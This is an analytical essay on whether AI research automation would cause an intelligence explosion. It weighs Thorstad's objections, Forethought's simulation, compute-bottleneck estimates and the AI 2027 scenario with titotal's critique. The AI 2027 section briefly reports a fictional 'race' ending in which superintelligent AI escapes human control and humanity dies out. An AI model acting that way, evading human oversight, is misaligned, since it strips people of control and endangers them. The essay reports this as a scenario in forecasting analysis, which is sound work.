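### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

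Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He thinks such a strong claim starts with a low probability and needs a lot of evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model of world population projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

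Thorstad is partly arguing against a stronger claim than Chalmers's. He mostly has in mind hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and notes that doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase. But twenty years is well within Chalmers's "within decades". So even if Thorstad is right that hyperbolic growth is very unlikely, he refutes Chalmers only if he also shows that growth would probably be slower than a steady exponential.

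His main argument for this is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also relies on Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones will not remove it.

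Thorstad uses the same finding against Bostrom, who had argued that improving AI would become easier as it became more intelligent. Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant research effort had produced the steady doublings, but the effort had grown 18-fold. Correcting this weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests, because Bostrom measures difficulty by the effort needed to add one unit of capability, while the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed to keep up the pace of doubling. Over about four decades, the number of components on a chip doubled some 21 times, a two-millionfold increase. The effort needed per added component therefore fell about a hundred-thousandfold, even with 18 times as many researchers. Thorstad's objection therefore also depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

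He supports that claim with work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also points out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people will believe.

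This is good evidence against inferring growth in intelligence directly from growth in chips, but weaker evidence about how intelligence itself grows, because the result again depends on the scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A player who gains Elo points at a steady rate therefore multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent at a steady rate. Chess programs also went from being beatable by humans to playing far better than any human during this supposedly slow growth, although it took decades and enormous increases in computing power.

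Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. New chip factories and power stations, for example, take years to build. A bottleneck like this would stop progress from accelerating for ever, but it would not prevent superintelligence, and research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Physical limits also mean that growth must end somewhere, and some transistors are already only about ten atoms across, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence.

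### Researchers who can be copied

Many of the replies to Thorstad accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI could increase the number of researchers looking for them. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train. Once an AI can do the same work, a company can run another copy as soon as it has a chip available.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains how this changes a standard economic model of research. In the model, progress depends on the number of researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, and every advance makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows down. But AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software. If research doubles the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then work on the next doubling. Progress accelerates if the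 added labour outweighs the added difficulty.

In the case of Moore's law, for example, the number of human researchers grew 18-fold over four decades and 21 doublings, which kept the pace of doubling roughly steady. Each doubling required about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. If AI software became harder to improve at only that rate, while each doubling of its efficiency also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty and progress would speed up. So the finding that Thorstad relies on is compatible with acceleration.

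That calculation assumes that AI software resembles chips, that extra copies are as useful as extra people, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not hold the copies up. In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defend the idea of an intelligence explosion against Thorstad and other sceptics. A commenter in the paper's online discussion objected that copies are not as good as people, because human researchers bring different training and ideas, while copies of one AI are identical.

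Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that hires more engineers has to go further down the list of applicants, while one that copies Ava keeps getting people as good as Ava, who can retrain and develop new ideas. The commenter granted that a couple of extra Avas would help about in proportion, but expected a firm made up entirely of Avas to share Ava's blind spots. Both points are reasonable, but neither person had measurements of how much a thousandth copy adds. Developers could reduce the shared blind spots, though probably not eliminate them, by training the copies differently.

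Ord agrees with Thorstad on one important point. He shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the *generation time*, the time it takes one AI system to produce the next, shrinks toward zero. Training runs and experiments take time, and at some point developers will no longer be able to shorten them. Once the generation time is fixed, no improvement per generation, however large, produces that kind of growth. Chalmers had described a case in which the generation time does shrink toward zero, because each generation of machines works twice as fast as the last, but he said that physical laws would stop this process.

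Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at any finite date. For instance, a quantity could be squared at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000. Ruling out hyperbolic growth therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion, even one that would look abrupt to the people living through it.

### Possible, likely, or likely and fast

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong hypothesis from a weak one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and that its supporters have much better arguments. In the 2025 interview, Thorstad criticised unnamed defenders of a "weak" hypothesis. He said they claim neither that growth will accelerate nor that it will carry AI orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called this "an entirely different claim" and accused them of backing away from what people had said before.

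Thorstad is right that evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one, but the weaker claim could still be true even if his objections to the stronger one succeed. AI could become superintelligent through steady growth or a short burst of acceleration, so a forecaster who rejects hyperbolic growth still has to assign probabilities to those outcomes.

Chalmers makes a strong case that superintelligence is *possible*. Nobody in this dispute has given a good reason to think that intelligence stops near the human level, and Thorstad says that his doubts do not make the singularity physically impossible. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly bases its plans on the assumptions that progress will not stop at the level of the most capable humans and that automated research *could* set off accelerating growth.

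The argument also supports *likely*, though less firmly, if that means that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI within many decades unless something prevents it. Over such a long period, this could happen even if research does not accelerate and gains shrink somewhat from one generation to the next. A credence above one-half in this conditional claim seems reasonable. Someone who expects the gains to shrink quickly could reasonably have a lower credence, since neither Chalmers nor Thorstad has measured them.

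The argument gives little support to *likely and fast*. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades, and he expects something quicker because computer hardware is fast and progress in computing has been rapid. A forecast of superintelligence within a few years of AGI needs evidence about how quickly AI research gets harder and how much each added AI researcher contributes. Existing estimates are imprecise. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite one with a 90 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.42, and progress accelerates only if the true value is above 1. They had printed the lower bound as 0.082, but Kirk-Giannini accepted a reader's correction.

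## The Forethought model of AI speeding up its own research

Chalmers's argument depends on whether each gain in AI helps to produce another gain of similar size. The research organisation Forethought has simulated this process, and its results are among the most cited probabilities for the middle of the chain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 percent chance that AI that automates research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

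Both figures are conditional on the second step of the chain. The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden picture this AI as thirty copies of every human researcher, each thinking thirty times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden also hold the number of chips fixed. Any acceleration in their simulation is therefore a *software intelligence explosion*, driven by better algorithms and data. They measure progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. It has grown roughly tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase. They attribute about half of recent progress to software and half to extra computing power. To produce three years of progress in one year without new chips, software would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently.

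### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the level of software. *S* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, for example by running twice as many equally good AI researchers. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. The model is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β),

where *c* is a constant that sets the starting pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it grow only about 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was Thorstad's main objection to rapid growth. Each doubling of *S* divides the growth rate by 2^β if research effort stays the same.

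Once AI does the research, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is Ord's condition that the added labour must outweigh the added difficulty. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2. Ten doublings multiply *S* by 1,024 and the growth rate by 1,024^0.1, which is 2. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and the growth rate halves over the same ten doublings. A small error in estimating r can therefore change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion.

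The error matters less over a short period. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold increase, or three years of progress. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take seven and a half months when r is 1.2 and fourteen months when r is 0.8. But by the fifteenth month, the equation makes software infinitely good when r is 1.2, which is impossible, so the equation needs an upper limit. When r is 0.8, software has doubled about ten and a half times by then.

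### Estimating r from past research

When software has grown at a steady rate, the extra researchers must have just offset the extra difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate r by counting how many times software doubled each time effort doubled.

Some of the best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compared the fall in computing power needed to recognise images equally well with the growth in research effort, and found an r of about 1.4. Estimates for other kinds of software are mixed, with r below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and well above 1 for programs that solve large logic problems. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of evidence in an earlier Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*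 (2025), to argue that such an explosion is plausible.

Davidson then adjusted the computer vision figure. He raised it because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and because developers also improve models after training them. He lowered it because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing in this scenario, and because ideas may become harder to find at an increasing rate. His central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

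The starting estimate of 1.4 is a rough measurement from a neighbouring field. The adjustments to it and the width of the range are judgements. Nobody has observed how r behaves when AI systems do all the research.

### From three ranges to a probability

The simulation has two other important inputs. One is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that progress becomes harder as software approaches those limits.

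| Input | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | Past data, mainly from computer vision, adjusted by judgement |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times the recent pace | Judgement |
| Room for improvement | 6 to 16 factors of ten | Interviews and judgement |

Davidson estimated the limits by interviewing people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be. Other people then reviewed the results. He calls these estimates "especially speculative".

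Davidson and Houlden used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, calculates how software would improve with those values, and repeats this many times. The reported probability is the share of runs in which progress was fast enough. They spread the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

With this sampling method, r starts above 1 in 58 percent of runs. If Davidson had chosen a central estimate of 0.8 with an equally wide range, the share would have been 40 percent. The data do little to rule out either central estimate.

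The simulation would give nearly the same results without any acceleration, so its 60 percent is not the probability that progress accelerates. If r were exactly 1 and the limits were far away, software would keep improving at the pace it had on the first day. Three years of progress in one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and 60 percent of the range from 2 to 32 on the logarithmic scale is that high. Ten years of progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a probability of 17 percent. The published figures are 60 and 20 percent.

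The initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as r for the first year, and there is less data on it. It bears on the third step of the chain, that research speeds up, while r matters more for the fourth, that the speed-up lasts. Neither figure directly gives the probability of superintelligence, because a forecaster still has to decide whether a thousandfold increase in effective compute would be enough to produce it.

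### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

The main objection to the model is that AI research is experimental. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and this takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using 2 percent more computing power per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarce input limits overall progress.

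Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the condition for acceleration when computing power stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by the weight of labour in research, and the result must exceed 1. If labour has a weight of one-third and computing power two-thirds, r must be above 3.
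- If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

An estimate by Anson Ho and Whitfill shows how much the middle case can matter. According to an automated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they used data from an AI laboratory with growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff. Weighting computing power at two-thirds gives a growth rate of about 1.15 for the combined research input, which makes r about 0.96. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and the effective r falls to about 0.3, below the bottom of Davidson's range.

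When σ is below 1 there is also a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives these maximums on the assumption that labour and computing power have equal weight:

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
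| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI, who raised this form of the objection, cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, software progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. Since three years of progress in one year requires an average of six times the recent pace, the forecast's 60 percent would fall to nearly zero. No other change discussed here affects the forecast as much, but this one relies on an estimate from manufacturing rather than AI research.

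### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They looked at how research computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

Their baseline version has two inputs, labour and raw computing power, and gives a σ of 2.58. This would mean that when computing power halved in price relative to staff, companies used six times as much of it per employee. The inputs would then be strong substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not stop an explosion.

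The other version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

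The two versions use the same companies and years but produce different results because Whitfill and Wu do not know whether progress depends on computing power in general or on experiments near the frontier.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The version with frontier experiments calculates the number of those experiments by dividing research computing power by training computing power, so Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that this number never changed. They warn that the estimate from this version "could be badly wrong" if it did.

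The baseline estimate of 2.58 is less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, they got 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies complements, while 2.58 implies substitutes. Using only the years from 2020 on, they got 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Companies may also have bought more chips because larger models worked better, regardless of chip prices, in which case the estimate would partly reflect enthusiasm for scaling.

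These results should make a forecaster less sure of either extreme, but they give little reason to prefer one version over the other. Whitfill and Wu observe that if the baseline were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate. The change counts against the baseline, but the baseline has the better data.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought had answered the objection before Whitfill and Wu published their paper. Its research note lists many reasons to think chips would be less of a bottleneck in AI research than in a factory.

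Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would increase research labour by many factors of ten while the number of chips stayed the same. No one has tested the formula that far outside the range of the data. This is a good reason to distrust both the maximum speeds in the table and a forecast that there is no maximum.

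The factory estimates also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but few people would deny that choosing better experiments reduces the number of chips needed.

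Forethought's most important point is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, so the condition for acceleration is again r > 1, even if the inputs are complements.

This answer works only if experiments with models of a given ability remain informative. A sceptic can say that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs, and that more efficient software does not let them run more of these, because companies also use the gains to make the largest models better. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments researchers can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's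 supply of AI chips. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. This is strong evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Forethought also finds the low maximum speeds unbelievable. It expects that trillions of superintelligent researchers starting work today could improve AI software more than ten times as fast as people do, and probably more than thirty times. It therefore puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that bottlenecks appear only after AI labour has grown by several factors of ten. But Forethought says that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and that the earlier report's value of 1 was "likely a bit too high".

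Even within this range, the effect can appear fairly early. With a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips, the formula implies that progress is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 and about 10 times as fast if it is 0.83. With a hundred times as much labour, the figures are 10 and 6. That is the difference between comfortably reaching three years of progress in one year and barely reaching it.

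Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a larger event, in which effective compute increases by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. That would be five years of progress in one. The range is a personal judgement made after weighing the objection, and its width is probably more informative than its midpoint.

### Doubts about the numbers and doubts about the model

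A forecaster can be unsure about the numbers in a model (*parameter uncertainty*) or about the model itself (*model uncertainty*). Davidson and Houlden do not know r, so they run their simulation with many values of it. This deals with parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty, because if the equation leaves out something important, more runs will not fix it.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes one such omission. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they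 have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work can raise this limit, as can faster chips, which shorten the experiments themselves. The result depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, r > 1 still means an explosion.
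- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that an estimate of r above 1 does not establish this and that hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit rises. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion if chips and other inputs stay fixed.

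Chips may not stay fixed, however. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. For instance, better software can help engineers design better chips, and economic growth can pay for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. Software can therefore contribute to an explosion even if its own r is below 1.

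In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Six years is much longer than the months after automation in which an explosion might otherwise be forecast, and would give governments and companies more time to interfere. The simple version of the model does not represent this interference.

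Automation may also remain incomplete for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that when AI can do only some research tasks, and the tasks are complements, human labour limits research even if computing power is unlimited. If σ between tasks is 0.5, automating half of them can raise research capacity at most fourfold. Automating 90 percent can raise it at most a hundredfold, and 99 percent ten-thousandfold, so the limit depends heavily on the last few tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

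Other recent models add more possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts separately for the computing power used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also includes a shortage of training data as something that could slow software progress. A researcher could give each bottleneck its own range of values in a larger simulation. This would turn some model uncertainty into parameter uncertainty, but only for bottlenecks that someone has thought of.

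Some corrections to the model could raise its forecast. In an online discussion of the simulation, Davidson agreed that it was "totally fair" to say that his uncertainty about the limits of software was much wider than the range he had used. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions. The simulation also leaves out growth in chips, which makes it more cautious.

### What the simulation is worth to someone who doubts it

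Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model has roughly the right structure. If it does, she accepts its 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one year. If it does not, she puts the chance at 10 percent. Her overall credence should be 0.5 × 60 plus 0.5 × 10, or 35 percent. The 50 and the 10 are invented, and the simulation cannot supply either. Someone who trusted the model equally but thought such a fast year 40 percent likely even if the structure were wrong would arrive at 50 percent.

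Doubters should therefore be swayed by the 60 percent figure only as far as they trust the equation and the ranges. The figure is not independent of Davidson's own opinion, because his estimate of the initial speed-up went into it and largely determines the answer. Another group running the same equation with similar guesses would also add very little evidence.

The model is more useful for working out what a reader has to believe to justify her forecast. Suppose she rejects the idea of an accelerating explosion but thinks that a company with fully automated research would improve its software eight times as fast from the start. She should still expect more than three years of progress in the first year if that pace holds. To give that much progress a low probability, she has to argue that the initial speed-up would be small or would fade quickly. An r slightly below 1 is not enough to show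 this, and the best available argument for it is the shortage of chips for experiments.

Experiments could settle some of this before any company automates all of its research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their progress depends on chips. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when additional agents start duplicating each other's work. If a thousand agents with a fixed number of chips made little more progress than a hundred, even with good tools for coordinating them, the upper part of the 2-to-32 range would be hard to defend.

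## AI 2027: a dated scenario offered as a best guess

The Forethought simulation starts on the day AI takes over a company's research, without specifying when that will be. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a month for it. The scenario, published that April, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario of the following five years had held up well. He wrote the new one with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the group's material into a story.

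In AI 2027, OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI help, and in March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than any person. Each later milestone takes between one and five months. In the "race" ending, superintelligent AI escapes human control and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a small group holds most of the power.

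Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not making recommendations. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, discarded the first complete version and started again, using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. This process produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so "best guess" describes that ending less well.

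### The most likely year and the median year

In November 2025 the group added a note to the front page to explain that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians had been somewhat later. The invented distributions below show how two people can share a mode but have medians as far apart as Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031.

| Year AGI arrives | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
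| 2026 or earlier | 13% | 5% |
| 2027 | 22% | 13% |
| 2028 | 18% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 7% | 8% |
| 2031 | 5% | 6% |
| Later or never | 25% | 46% |

Forecasters A and B both consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. A gives it a 35 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year, and B gives it 18 percent. A's cumulative probability passes 50 percent during 2028, and B's during 2031. Someone who knows only their most likely year can't tell these forecasts apart, and would probably overestimate the chance each gives to AGI by the end of 2027.

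By publication, the story's dates also no longer matched its authors' views. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. It moved to 2028 about two months before publication, but the group kept the story's original dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

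The newspapers that later compared the 2027 mode with the new model's default date made another mistake, because that date came from Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's. Part of the delay they reported was therefore a difference between the two men's forecasts, although Kokotajlo's own median had also moved later.

### Four milestones in nine months

The last part of the story relies on a supplement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that the first of four milestones arrives in March 2027 and estimate how long the other three would take:

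- A *superhuman coder* does the coding work of the company's best engineer thirty times as fast. The company can run thirty of them for every human researcher, using 5 percent of its computing power.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human researcher at the whole job, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
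- An *ASI* has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more computing power. It then estimates a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster software improves when AI at that level does the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the simulation (80% interval) | Time to the next milestone with humans alone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
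|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

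By the median estimates, the research that the scenario completes in nine months would take humans more than a century. The simulation's median for the same step is about thirteen months, so even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, ASI probably won't follow by December. The interval for ASI also leaves about a 10 percent chance that, without more computing power for training, it arrives after 2100.

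### One gap in numbers

The second gap, from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, would take humans 19 years. If AI made research 25 times as fast throughout, it would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the AI keeps improving along the way, and by the end it makes research 250 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially between the two values, which gives

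(19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years,

or about three and a half months. That is the median they report.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years partly from a guess. They suppose that the field has done the equivalent of 10 years of research, at its 2025 pace, when an AI first matches the company's median researcher. They guess that humans would need 5 more years to get from there to the superhuman researcher, which multiplies the total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so they apply that factor twice. This raises the total from 15 years to 33.75 and so adds about 19 years.

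If the guess is 10 years instead of 5, the factor is 2 and the same calculation gives 60 years. The gap then takes about eleven months instead of three and a half. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of 1 to 25 years for the guess.

The guess of 5 years also implies a value for r, which determines whether progress accelerates in the Forethought model. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that value as about 4, while Davidson's central estimate is 1.2. They argue that the usual estimates measure how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance, and so miss abilities that older methods could not have produced with any amount of compute. This is a sensible reason to go above 1.2, but they had no measurement to show how far.

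### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. First, they listed the ways a superhuman researcher would save time and multiplied the savings. This gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The second estimate started from informal polls about how much researchers would slow down if they lost nine-tenths of their computing power, and came to 26. The third used an earlier survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who had guessed that thirty fast copies of every employee would speed up overall progress about fivefold. Two adjustments raised this to 24.

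The agreement between the estimates of 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from asking eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rejected estimate was about sixteen times as large as these two.

The simulation treats the multipliers as exact, but the calculation that gave 26 has a 90 percent interval from 8 to 139. If the multiplier still rose tenfold, the second gap would take eleven months to cross with a starting value of 8 and about three weeks with a starting value of 139. The intervals in the table should therefore be even wider.

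Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters' combined medians were 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They thought this was unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

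Readers outside the group have found the final multipliers hard to picture. By the end of the story, research runs 2,500 times faster, making roughly a decade of progress every day or so. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* asks what a team of superintelligent AIs would do to achieve this. It also criticizes the scenario for giving too little detail about which activities make up AI research. Without such a list, nobody can check which activities could run thousands of times faster.

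### titotal's critique of the first date

The most detailed criticism concerns an earlier part of the forecast, the arrival of the superhuman coder. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code behind that date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) explains that the forecast extends a trend in the *time horizon* of AI systems, measured by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given rate of success.

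The simpler of the group's two models starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and a doubling time of four and a half months. In about 40 percent of the runs, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

in total, however many there are. The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so AI passes any threshold by then.

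Titotal objected that the starting point hardly matters with this curve. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. An AI that starts at 15 minutes reaches that horizon after about 16 doublings, which take 37 months. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, needs about 52 doublings but takes only eight months longer. With a steady doubling time, the two would take about 6 and 20 years.

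The 10 percent reduction was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model, and the original version included no uncertainty about its size. Titotal also found the arguments for the curve weak. One of them, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, supported slower growth.

The curves fitted the past badly too. The forecasters added a speed-up from AI research tools to every curve, so even the one they called exponential grows faster than exponentially. When titotal projected this speed-up back in time, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. A graph that members of the group had shared as their prediction did not come from the model.

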